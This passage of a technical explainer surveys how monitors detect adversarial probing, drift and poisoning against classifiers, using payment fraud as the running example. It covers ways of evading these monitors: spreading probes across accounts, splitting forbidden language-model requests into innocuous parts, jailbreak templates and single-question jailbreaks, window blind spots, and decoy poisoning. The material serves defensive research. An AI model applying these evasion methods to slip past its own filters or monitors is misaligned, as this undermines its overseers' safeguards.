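Neither type of store can detect an attacker who sends no probes. Such an attacker trains their own similar classifier, finds an adversarial example for it, and hopes the example also fools the target. In tests by Chen and colleagues, images made this way fooled an ordinary classifier up to 74% of the time. Training the classifier on similar images reduced this to at most 16%, but raised its error rate on unaltered images from 8% to 15%.

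Chen and colleagues also point out that their monitor protects only against attackers who want a particular image misclassified. An attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated images, and a classifier that is right 92% of the time will get one wrong after about 13 tries. Many fraudsters are closer to this second kind of attacker, since any large payment that passes will do. They may still try variations of a payment that has already passed, as Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker does, and this produces a series of similar inputs.

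### Probes that move in large steps

Malware authors can't make the small, smooth changes that image attackers use, because a program either contains a certain function call or doesn't, and the altered program must still do its harm. They therefore tend to add many pieces of legitimate programs at a time until the classifier labels the result benign. A monitor that measures only overall similarity can rate successive versions as quite different.

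*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several signs instead. Its monitor keeps one history of up to 10,000 queries from all users and calculates six scores for each new program. One score measures the program's distance from the most similar earlier query. Another counts the features it shares with an earlier query, because the attacker has to keep the harmful core the same while adding things around it. Two scores check for an unusually large number of features. The last two come from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary programs rebuilds unusual ones badly. A small model trained on examples of attacks and normal use then combines the six scores to predict whether an attack is under way.

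With MalProtect in place, attackers who could see only the verdicts reached an evasion rate of at most about 18%. The same attack exceeded 60% in most cases against three earlier kinds of stateful defence, which Rashid and Such had adapted from other fields. MalProtect needed two to seven queries to detect an attack, depending on the dataset. Its decisions depended most on the autoencoder score based on the training data, and less on the similarity scores. Attackers who had the classifier's training data reached about 20%, and a further attack designed with full knowledge of MalProtect brought no significant improvement. However, Rashid and Such, who built MalProtect, devised that last attack themselves and tested only one strategy.

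An operator can also count how many of an account's queries fall close to the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this for image classifiers. It treats a query as close to the boundary if the classifier gives the two most likely labels almost the same probability, and it flags accounts with many such queries. A card processor could similarly count payments that score near the blocking threshold. If 2% of ordinary payments fall in a narrow band around the threshold, an account with 100 payments should have about two there, and 20 would be suspicious.

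This method doesn't depend on the probes resembling each other, but it has two weaknesses. An attacker with 100 accounts can spread those 20 payments so thinly that no account looks unusual. The evidence also arrives late, because by the time many queries are near the boundary, the attacker has almost located it and could finish the search from a different account.

### Why detection has a ceiling

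In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues reported in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that an adaptive attack raised success rates against four stateful defences, including Blacklight, from near 0% to near 100%. Blacklight's designers had run their own tests of adaptive attacks, which involved adding noise, rotating the images and pausing until the store was emptied. They concluded that even the fastest attacker who paused would need about three years.

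A stricter threshold would catch more probes, but it would also flag more honest users. Hooda and colleagues study this trade-off with a deliberately simple monitor. It rounds every feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result is identical to that of an earlier one. Each ordinary query belongs to its own whole number and causes a false positive if it strays far enough to round to a different one. The attacker takes an ordinary query and adds random noise with standard deviation β. With a single feature, the detection rate is at most

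1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))(1 − α),

where α is the false-positive rate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The part containing Φ is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit, which is enough to carry a value from the middle of its interval into the next.

| Spread of the probes, β | Highest detection rate if α is 0.1% | Highest detection rate if α is 10% |
|---|---|---|
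| 0.25 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 71% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |

In this toy model, accepting a hundred times as many false positives raises the detection rate by at most six percentage points, while doubling the spread of the probes lowers it by about 30 points. Hooda and colleagues also prove a more general limit for monitors that keep similar inputs close together. That limit depends on how far apart ordinary queries are compared with the attacker's probes. In experiments with Blacklight and a similar monitor called PIHA, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and widely spread probes made the trade-off worse.

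Ordinary payment inputs are often close together, so a threshold wide enough to connect a fraudster's probes may also connect a commuter's coffee purchases.

An attacker who spreads out the probes learns less from them. An image attacker uses nearby queries to learn which small change will fool the classifier, and Hooda and colleagues found that more widely spaced queries were a worse guide to the direction of that change. The same happens in the earlier example, where an attacker could find a payment limit below $1,024 in ten probes by halving the range. If the monitor flags any payment within $50 of an earlier one from the same account, the attacker can safely send four probes, starting with $512, but the fifth would be only $32 from an earlier one. The limit could then be anywhere in a $64 range, and the attacker has to stay at the bottom of that range to be safe. A monitor can therefore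 reduce what attackers learn even without catching them, though an attacker with a second account could continue the search there.

### Judging the whole series

Adaptive attackers can keep every pair of queries just below a similarity threshold, but it is harder to keep thousands of queries from forming a pattern. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that looks for this pattern. Like CUSUM, it can combine many weak pieces of evidence into a clear signal. The monitor draws a graph with each query as a point, linked to the most similar earlier queries. An attacker typically sends a group of variations around one image, moves a step towards the boundary, and sends another group, so the graph grows like a tree. Ordinary queries form loose, random groups. A statistical test based on the combined similarities rules out most harmless queries, and a graph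 neural network checks the rest.

On four image datasets, the adaptive attack from 2023 succeeded 4.08% of the time against this monitor, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The false-positive rate was 0.04%. The attack was developed against older monitors, so these results don't measure how well an attack designed to disguise the graph could do.

The method Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 uses the order of the classifier's answers. It first groups related queries into sequences with a loose similarity test. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, the monitor takes the label the classifier gave the first query and tracks the probability of that label through the rest. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values a few steps apart are more strongly correlated than chance would explain. An attacker chooses each query in response to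 earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to move in one direction. With stills from a fixed camera, the probabilities mostly fluctuate at random. The operator can run this test even if users see only the final label, because the probabilities are available inside the system.

With this second step, the new monitor flagged none of the 100 sequences of camera stills and still detected all 100 attack sequences. A camera filming a sunset might be harder, since the steadily changing light could make the probabilities drift. The method is also slower than Blacklight to identify an attack, needing about 20 queries on small images and 45 on large ones.

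In a mixed stream of attacks, photographs and camera stills, the monitor detected all the attack queries, and its false-positive rate averaged zero for small images and 6% for large ones. The paper sometimes defines that rate as the share of harmless inputs flagged and sometimes as the share of flags that are wrong, but only the first definition fits the reported numbers. On a service with a million queries a day, 6% would mean 60,000 false flags. Most services would probably see fewer, because the test stream contained unusually many camera stills.

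Lee and colleagues also ran the 2023 attack against the similarity step alone, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, it succeeded in 35% or 55% of attempts on large images, depending on the basic attack it was built on, and never on small ones. The same adaptive attack on the same monitor has thus had success rates from zero to nearly 100% in different teams' tests. A low success rate against a new defence may therefore reflect a weak version of the attack rather than a strong monitor. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attacker who plans around the correlation test.

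### Requests that no account connects

Some attackers split a forbidden request to a language model into several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. This is not probing in the strict sense, because the attacker obtains useful material along the way, but the monitor similarly has to connect inputs that look innocent individually. Comparing their wording doesn't help much, because the questions may concern quite different subjects. An attacker can also send each question from a different account.

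*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) uses no account information. It relies on two neural networks, each of which turns a request into a list of numbers. One represents the request's literal meaning. Sun and colleagues trained the other on thousands of harmful goals that language models had split into parts, so that parts of the same goal end up close together even if their wording has nothing in common.

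TwinGate first checks whether a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't look like a coordinated attack. Otherwise, it compares the request's apparent goal with those of all stored requests and blocks the request if any of them is close enough.

TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the split requests in the test data while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the block came at the second or third part, so the attacker had usually already received one or two answers. Because harmful requests are rare, most blocks could still fall on harmless ones. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 attackers each split up one harmful goal, a monitor with these rates would interrupt about 76 of the attackers and block about 2,000 harmless requests.

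Sun and colleagues then tested attackers who adapted to the defence:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence in place | About 99% |
| TwinGate, standard attack | About 9% |
| TwinGate, attacker rewords every part | About 16% |
| TwinGate, attacker knows the model's exact weights | At most 18% |

More attempts didn't noticeably help the attackers. Every failed attempt stayed in the store and made the next part of the same goal easier to recognise. When the researchers simulated an attacker who tried to fill the store with misleading entries to make TwinGate block honest users, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. As with the other defences, the designers ran these tests themselves.

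Memory limits how far back such a monitor can look. A single 40-gigabyte GPU held six million requests, but the system slowed sharply at seven million. At 1,000 requests a second, six million arrive in 100 minutes, so a patient attacker could wait until the earlier parts of an attack were gone. TwinGate counters this by merging similar old requests into one entry and deleting the entries that have gone longest without a match. In tests that spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible, performance held up well when the store could hold a quarter of the traffic, but fell severely when it could hold only a tenth.

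### Counting flags across accounts

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute broke leading language-model filters with an automated attack. The attack drew many flags, so the institute recommended batch-level monitoring, which tests a collection of inputs from many users for unusual patterns. The filter already produces these flags, but how clearly they reveal an attack depends on where the operator counts them.

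Suppose a filter receives a million queries a day, 1,000 from each of 1,000 accounts, and flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000 on an average day. If each query has the same independent chance of being flagged, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 71. Now suppose an attacker's probing adds 200 flags.

| Where the operator counts | Usual flags | Standard deviation | Extra flags | Excess in standard deviations |
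|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 5,000 | 71 | 200 | 2.8 |
| One account that sends all the probes | 5 | 2.2 | 200 | 90 |
| One of 200 accounts that share the probes | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Those 200 accounts together | 1,000 | 32 | 200 | 6.3 |

Probes that all come from one account are easy to spot. If the attacker divides them among 200 accounts, as card testers divide their purchases among merchants, each account has about six flags instead of five, which is a common fluctuation. The total for the whole service is more informative, because the probes raise it by 2.8 standard deviations, an excess that would occur by chance only about once in 390 days.

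Counting the 200 accounts as a group works much better, but the operator has to know that they belong together. Shared payment details or synchronised activity may connect them. Trying many groupings risks a false alarm, because some group will have a large excess by chance.

Real traffic varies much more than this calculation allows. Queries from the same person resemble each other, a news event can send thousands of people to the same sensitive subject, and an update to the filter changes the flag rate overnight. If the underlying rate typically moves by 0.05 percentage points a day, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 505 instead of 71. The 200 extra flags then raise the total by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the attacker could cause about 1,400 extra flags before the total looked as unusual as 200 made it look in the simple model.

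An operator who has identified a suspicious group can remove some of this variation by comparing the group with the other 800 accounts on the same day. If a news event raises everyone's flag rate equally, the comparison cancels out the increase, and the group's excess is still about 5.7 standard deviations. But events rarely affect all customers equally. If the 200 accounts belong to medical students in the week before an exam on poisons, they will also be flagged more often than the others.

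## Can a monitor catch the jump itself?

If the operator misses the probing, the next chance to detect the attack is during the jump. A simple count is enough to detect some jumps, such as hailstorm spam. A jump is harder to detect if the attacker changes the payload and keeps the volume modest. For example, when a fraud ring switches from its old methods to one that works, the number of payments may hardly change. The monitor then has to detect a change in the inputs or in how the classifier responds to them.

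### Watching every feature, or watching accuracy

An operator who can't predict the next attack might monitor every feature. A detector called HDDDM does this by comparing each feature's histogram in a reference window with its histogram in the current window. It calculates the Hellinger distance between each feature's two histograms, which is zero when they are identical, and averages the distances over all features. It raises an alarm when the average is unusually large.

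Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, argue that such detectors raise too many alarms because they ignore the classifier. Suppose a payment model gives no weight to the browser's language. If a software update changes that field for millions of customers, the detector raises an alarm even though every payment still gets the same score.

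Large samples make the problem worse. If a card processor compares two days with a million payments each, the difference in a feature's average has a standard error of about 0.0014 standard deviations. A shift of 0.005 standard deviations is then highly statistically significant but almost certainly irrelevant to fraud. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing whether the new data are substantively worse, judging by how many outliers they contain, instead of whether the old and new data follow the same distribution, as ordinary tests do.

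Testing features one by one also multiplies false alarms, as running many separate CUSUMs does. With 50 independent features, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one alarm will go off in 39% of comparisons on unchanged data.

A fall in accuracy always matters, but measuring it takes labels. Sethi and Kantardzic estimated that labelling 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily posts would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 workers. In payments, the labels also arrive so late that the jump may be over before the measured accuracy falls.

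### Inputs near the decision boundary

Sethi and Kantardzic's compromise is Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3). It can raise an alarm without labels, but it monitors only the margin, the region where the classifier has low confidence. The margin density is the share of inputs that fall in this region.

Some classifiers define a margin during training. For others, Sethi and Kantardzic train many small models, each on a random half of the features, and average their predictions. An input is in the margin if the averaged probabilities of "legitimate" and "malicious" differ by no more than 0.5. A payment with a 35% chance of being fraudulent is in the margin, while one with a 10% chance is outside it.

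The method works because many changes affect only some of the features. If fraudsters start sending smaller payments but still use new accounts, the models that rely on the amount begin to classify those payments differently from the models that rely on the account's age, and more payments fall into the margin.

MD3 updates the margin density after every input by the rule

MDₜ = λMDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Sₜ,

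where Sₜ is 1 if the new input is in the margin and 0 otherwise. The constant λ is (N − 1)/N, so with N = 500 each new input has a weight of 1/500 and older ones gradually fade. MD3 suspects drift when the density moves too many standard deviations away from its value in the training data, in either direction. The operator then labels the next N inputs and retrains the classifier only if its accuracy has really fallen.

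In one simulation, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted the data by the same amount in two opposite directions, and the Hellinger distance was 0.58 both times. The shift towards the decision boundary raised the margin density by 42 percentage points and the error rate by five. The shift away from the boundary lowered the margin density by four points and caused no errors, so an alarm would have been useless.

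Another experiment scrambled a quarter of the features for one class in each of six standard datasets. When the least informative features were scrambled, which hardly affected accuracy, HDDDM raised twelve false alarms and MD3 raised none. When the most informative features were scrambled, both methods detected the change in all six datasets, but HDDDM also raised six false alarms and MD3 raised one.

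The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on four security datasets that drift over time. The last column shows its accuracy if the operator learns every label immediately.

| Dataset | Never retrained | HDDDM | MD3 | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Phishing | 86.9 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Network intrusion | 79.6 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

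Across the four datasets, HDDDM raised seven false alarms and MD3 raised two. Checking the alarms required labelling 19% of the inputs with HDDDM and 11% with MD3. HDDDM still did better on the phishing data, where its extra alarms led to an extra retraining. Each dataset contained only one or two drifts that the fully labelled method could find, so the comparison is based on few events.

MD3 needs a classifier that spreads its weight over many features. It missed all the drift in the phishing data when the model relied on only a few. MD3 also missed a simulated change that moved every feature at once and jumped straight across the margin, raising the error rate by 50 percentage points. Sethi and Kantardzic considered such changes rare in practice, but an attacker can produce one deliberately.

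### Staying out of the margin

In their 2018 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic simulate an attacker who probes the classifier, trains a set of small models on its outputs, and discards every probe about which these models are less than 80% confident. The attacker then submits variations on the remaining probes. A fraudster who followed this method would give up payments that only just pass and copy those that pass easily.

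The researchers used four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten digits. In each simulated stream, the attack began after 10,000 of 20,000 inputs. MD3 detected none of the four attacks, and the classifier did no better with it than with no monitor.

The simulation tests only jumps that leave the share of malicious inputs unchanged, because half of the inputs were malicious both before and after the attack began. An attack that adds volume also dilutes the margin density. If 5% of ordinary payments are in the margin and an attacker adds 10% more payments that pass easily, outside the margin, the density falls to about 4.5%. MD3 reacts to falls as well as rises, so it might detect such an attack if the density is normally stable.

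### A model that the attacker can't probe

The same paper introduces Predict-Detect, which builds on the three marks of adversarial drift and assumes from the start that attackers will probe the classifier. The operator ranks the features by how well they separate malicious from legitimate inputs, then assigns them alternately to two sets. One set trains a prediction model, which decides what to block, and the other trains a detection model, whose verdicts outsiders never see. The system still collects every feature, so an attacker can't tell which model uses which features.

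For example, suppose a card processor's prediction model uses the payment amount and the type of merchant, and its detection model uses the hour and the age of the account. A fraudster who probes the system learns that it accepts an $80 payment at a grocery shop. The hour and the account's age never affect the answer, so the fraudster can't learn from probing which hours and account ages are typical of honest customers. If the fraudster then sends hundreds of such payments from new accounts at four in the morning, the prediction model accepts them, but the detection model rejects many.

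The monitor tracks how often the two models disagree, using the same update rule as MD3. When disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the operator labels a sample, checks whether accuracy has fallen, and if so retrains both models. The operator can keep the old division of features between the models or divide them again. The table gives the percentage accuracy over the whole stream for one attack.

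| Dataset | Never retrained | MD3 | Predict-Detect, old division | Predict-Detect, new division | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Phishing | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

Sethi and Kantardzic then simulated five attacks in a row, with the attacker probing the retrained classifier each time. Predict-Detect detected all of them. When it made a new division after each attack, its accuracy was on average 1.9 percentage points below that of the method given every label. When it kept the old division, the average gap was 3.6 points. MD3 raised two alarms on each of two datasets and none on the others.

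Sethi and Kantardzic report average label use of under 6%, but this figure mostly reflects how often they simulated attacks. Each alarm in the longer test required labels for 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs, so five attacks required labels for at least 5% of the inputs. A live system with rarer attacks would need a smaller share. The labels also arrived immediately, so a payment company would recover much more slowly than the simulation suggests.

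Withholding features from the prediction model makes it less accurate when there is no attack. Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security datasets in two, and the model trained on the worse half was usually within about one percentage point of a model trained on all the features. On the phishing data, however, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.1%, which more than doubles the errors. The operator can reduce this loss by hiding fewer features. Hiding only 10% of the important features still exposed the attacks, but with extra false alarms on two datasets. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding a quarter to a half.

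The operator can also use disagreement between models to choose which inputs to label. In a test where 5% of the inputs were malicious and the operator could label only 25 out of 500, a random sample was 4% malicious. When the operator took up to half the sample from inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% of the sample was malicious, so the classifier was retrained on far more examples of the attack.

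Fraud is usually much rarer than 5%, which weakens the signal. Suppose the models disagree on 3% of ordinary payments, and an attack raises fraud from 0.1% to 0.5% of all payments. If the models disagree on half of the new frauds, total disagreement rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 payments, the disagreement rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The operator would need roughly 100,000 payments before the rise exceeded three standard deviations.

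### What if the attacker knows about the hidden model?

Sethi and Kantardzic did not test an attacker who knew how the features were divided, or even one who knew that a detection model existed. They argue that the design doesn't depend on keeping the features secret. The attacker may know all of them but not how much each one matters, and probing can't reveal that as long as the detection model doesn't affect the answers.

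That protects against learning by probing, but an attacker can learn what honest inputs look like in other ways. A criminal who has bought real customers' shopping records can copy their habits in every respect that doesn't affect the profit. Even without those records, an attacker who knows about the hidden model could start from a genuine payment and change as little as possible. The simulated attacker varied all the features while exploring, which probably made the attacks easier to detect.

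An attacker can also learn from the operator's reaction. If one campaign lasts for days and another, which differs only in the time of day, stops working within hours, the attacker can guess that the hidden model uses the time of day. However, each comparison uses up a gap, whereas learning about the prediction model takes only a probe.

Redividing the features between the prediction and detection models after an attack moves hidden features into the prediction model, where the attacker can probe them. An attacker who keeps records over several rounds may eventually learn about all the features. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no such attack but recommend keeping the old division as long as it remains accurate enough. If that division has already leaked, the operator has no good option, because keeping it leaves the detection model exposed.

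Some features remain informative even if the attacker knows about them, so having them matters more than hiding them. A new delivery address is one example, because a thief who ships to the customer's old address loses the goods.

### Changes that no comparison of windows can reveal

Detectors that compare two windows have another weakness, which remains even with perfect features and unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues prove that the choice of windows alone determines which changes the detector cannot find.

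Let f(t) be the share of traffic at time t that belongs to some kind of input, such as small payments to one merchant, and assume that traffic arrives at a steady rate. A detector compares windows W₁ and W₂, with lengths |W₁| and |W₂|. In the ideal case without sampling error, a drift is invisible exactly when

(1/|W₁|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₁ = (1/|W₂|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₂

for every kind of input and every pair of windows that the detector compares. The reason is that a window mixes all its data together and discards their order. If every kind of input has the same average share in both windows, the two mixtures are identical, and no measure of distance can separate them. If any average differs, a suitable measure will detect it. The table applies the theorem to the three common ways of choosing a reference, with a current window that slides forward continuously.

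| Reference window | Changes that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| Slides along behind the current window and has the same length | Patterns that repeat with the length of the window |
| Stays fixed | Patterns that repeat with the length of the current window after the reference period, with the same average as in that period |
| Grows to include all past data | Any change within the first period, if the traffic afterwards stays constant at that period's average |

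A sudden, lasting jump that begins while the monitor is running falls in none of these blind spots, because for a time the current window contains more of the attack than the reference window does. The monitor is more likely to miss attacks that were already under way when it started. Suppose a fraud ring sends a burst of payments at three every morning, and the operator retrains the classifier and then restarts a detector that compares two sliding one-day windows. Each window always contains exactly one burst, so the attack creates no difference for the detector to find.

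Some detectors move their windows forward a whole block at a time, which lets an attacker rearrange the traffic within a block unnoticed. A fraudster who has been sending one payment an hour could send all 24 in one minute, and a detector that compares whole days would not react.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with a current window of 100 samples and 500 runs per setup. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, which should be close to zero if the detector finds the change. For a repeating pattern, the detector with two sliding windows gave values between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, so it found nothing, while growing references gave values of 0.00. For random changes in the first 100 samples followed by constant traffic, the sliding windows found what the growing reference missed. All but one of the results matched the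 theory.

Small changes in the set-up can change which patterns a monitor misses. A fixed reference of 100 samples missed the repeating pattern, but one of 150 samples detected it, presumably because one and a half repetitions have a different average from a single repetition.

Combining detectors works for the same reason. A drift escapes two detectors only if it is in both blind spots. To escape both a sliding and a growing reference, a pattern would have to repeat forever and stay constant after the first period, so it could never change. Two pairs of sliding windows can also help, depending on their lengths. Windows of 24 and 36 hours both miss a pattern that repeats every 12 hours, while the only patterns that windows of 24 and 25 hours both miss are those that repeat every hour. As with two CUSUMs side by side, the operator has to raise the thresholds to keep the total number of false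 alarms the same.

An operator may want a monitor to miss some changes. Comparing one-week windows usefully hid the effect of weekends in the water-network data, but it would also hide an attack that has recurred every Saturday since the monitor started. Hinder and colleagues note that some detectors avoid window attacks by looking for any change within a single window instead of comparing the averages of two.

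The distance measure can also miss some changes. A detector that checks features one at a time misses changes in how they go together. Suppose honest customers make large payments by day and small ones at night. If a fraud ring reversed this pattern, the overall distributions of amounts and hours could both stay the same. Matching both distributions exactly is difficult in a live payment stream because the ring controls only part of the traffic. Hinder and colleagues also caution that their invisible drifts may be numerically unstable.

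### When jailbreaks change

Hidden features and well-chosen windows help raise an alarm, but the classifier still has to adapt. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a jailbreak classifier can adapt without new human labels. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts are real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the jailbreaks come from a website where users shared and voted on templates that anyone could fill in with a forbidden question. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or a rapid rise in votes, to imitate how jailbreaks spread among users. The 3,000 attacks sampled this way come from only 76 templates.

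Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and never updated it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They compared it with a detector that labelled each week's new prompts, added them to its training data as if the labels were correct, and retrained on the enlarged set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this second detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed about 4%. Weekly retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

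Training a detector on its own labels works if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for last week's detector to recognise them. When the detector misses an attack, it labels the attack harmless and trains on that mistake. Starting with too few human labels has a similar effect. With one week of human labels at the start and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector that trained itself weekly caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by one that never changed. Retraining monthly instead of weekly lowered the self-trained detector's rate to 96.7%.

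The self-trained detector was tested on two abrupt changes, the automated attacks AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from the training data. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers and 14% of the GCG ones. An attacker who jumps to a new kind of payload would expect the same advantage.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that ignores how a prompt looks and tests what it does:

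1. A commercial moderation tool checks the language model's answer, and the monitor continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. Another language model separates the forbidden question from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor inserts ten other forbidden questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

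The repetition separates general-purpose jailbreaks from prompts that happened to get one bad answer. This monitor caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the harmful GCG prompts. On the original dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, and its accuracy didn't decline over time.

The monitor acts only after the language model has answered, so it can't stop the first use of a new jailbreak. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show analysts possible new threats, and examples of these could then improve the first detector. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false-positive rate would give analysts 10,000 false alarms a day, so they would need a way to group or rank the alerts.

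Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. They also exclude jailbreaks that take several turns or work for only one question. An attacker who knew about the second monitor could write a jailbreak that works for only one question. The monitor would miss it because the jailbreak would fail when the monitor inserted other questions. This caused some of the monitor's misses on the original data. The attacker would have to write a new jailbreak for each question, which took considerable effort in 2023 but is easier for an AI agent to automate.

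### Testing a whole batch of prompts

Both of these detectors judge one prompt at a time. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) follows the recommendation to monitor batches instead. Like the window detectors, a two-sample test compares two sets of data, here a batch of incoming prompts and a reference set without attacks. The test compares the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The operator needs no examples of attacks, so in principle the test can detect new kinds of attack.

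The operator needs calibration to know how large a difference can arise by chance. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for a different two-sample test, SPARKER, in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. They run the test many times on batches drawn from clean data and record the results. The p-value of a new batch is the share of clean batches that gave a more extreme result. If two of 1,000 clean batches did, the p-value is 0.002.

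Calibration also limits how flexible a test should be. SPARKER searches for regions where the new batch contains more or fewer points than expected from the reference. A very flexible search will find such regions in any batch, because random data always have clusters and gaps. It finds them in the calibration batches too, so the false-alarm rate stays correct, but a real attack has to stand out from larger chance results. Grosso and colleagues therefore limit SPARKER to a few regions and make them compete so that they don't all end up in the same place.

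Grosso and colleagues measured how often SPARKER detects anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is common in research but high for a live monitor. At that rate, a monitor that checks one batch an hour would raise more than one false alarm a day. An operator who tolerates one a month needs a rate of about 0.14% and well over 700 clean batches to calibrate it.

Larger batches make an attack easier to detect without raising the false-alarm rate. For example, the table shows how many prompts with a given property the operator should expect if all attack prompts and 2% of ordinary prompts have that property, and the attack makes up 1% of traffic.

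| Batch size | Ordinary number | Standard deviation | Extra from the attack | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 98 | 7.0 |

A service with a million prompts a day receives 10,000 in about 14 minutes, so the larger batch adds little delay. But it makes small natural changes statistically significant, and calibration on last month's clean traffic doesn't account for them.

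On a collection of jailbreaks against Meta's Llama 3 model, the ICML test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which features of the hidden states distinguish the batch, which an analyst can use to start investigating. These features separated jailbreaks that wrap the request in an elaborate set-up from those that ask directly, and they divided harmless prompts in the same way. A popular new application that sends long instructions with every request might therefore shift the hidden states in a similar direction to some attacks.

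The abstract reports no detection or false-alarm rates and no trial against attackers who know about the test. Such an attacker could slow down to dilute the attack in harmless traffic, and the abstract describes heavy dilution as a difficulty. As with CUSUM, if the attack's share of traffic halves, the operator needs about four times as much data for equally strong evidence.

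## Can an attacker corrupt the monitor's idea of normal?

Because traffic changes, operators keep updating both their classifiers and the monitor's record of ordinary traffic. Each update includes data that attackers helped to produce. Besides manipulating current traffic, an attacker can therefore try to change what the system learns, which researchers call poisoning. For example, the backdoors that Yudin and colleagues studied enter a classifier during retraining.

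An attacker can poison the monitor's data to fake a break, so that the operator retrains a working classifier on bad data or wastes investigators' time. Poisoning can also hide a real break with other traffic that cancels it out, or gradually shift the baseline until an attack looks normal.

### Faking a break and hiding one

An attacker can easily fake a change or hide a real one if the monitor tracks an average. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) simulates a stream of normally distributed data with a mean of zero, in which an attacker controls 10% of the observations. The attacker sets these to −3 for a while and then to +3, which moves the overall average from −0.3 to 0.3 even though the distribution of the clean data stays the same.

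To hide a break, the attacker offsets the change in the clean data. In another simulation, the mean of the clean data rises from 0 to 1.2, and the attacker controls 20% of the observations. The attacker sets them to 3 before the change and to −1.8 after it, which keeps the overall average at 0.6 throughout. The attacker has to know when the change will come, but someone planning the attack would know that.

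A fraudster could do something similar at a card processor. Suppose the average fraud score is 0.10, and an attack adds 100 payments that each score 0.05. About six decoy payments that each score 0.9 bring the average back to 0.10. The classifier blocks those six, so the attacker loses a few stolen cards to hide 100 successful payments. A monitor that compares whole histograms, like Feedzai's, could still detect the extra payments at both ends of the score range.

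Li and Yu also tampered with real data, a record of daily air pollution in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. They altered 100 of the first 1,000 values and 50 of the rest. Two existing methods designed to tolerate outliers had found two changes in the original record. After the tampering, they missed both and reported a false one. Li and Yu's proposed method still found the same two changes. It compares neighbouring windows using an average that ignores points outside the shortest interval containing most of the data. The basic version requires the operator to specify what share of the data may be contaminated, and nobody can estimate that share if the contamination can take any form. When competing methods find the right changes, they also tend to locate them more precisely than this method does.

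### A detector built to ignore false drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, study what happens to a classifier when a drift detector decides when to replace it. They divide poisoning into two types:

- **Instance-based poisoning** adds separate corrupted inputs, such as fraudulent payments labelled as genuine. Korycki and Krawczyk expect these to slow the classifier's adaptation to real drift but not to set off a false alarm.
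- **Concept-based poisoning** adds groups of inputs that resemble one another and so look like a new kind of traffic. These can cause false alarms as well as interfere with adaptation to real drift. They are also harder to filter out, because no single input stands out from its group.

A false alarm also uses up labels if the operator checks each alarm by labelling a sample, as Predict-Detect does.

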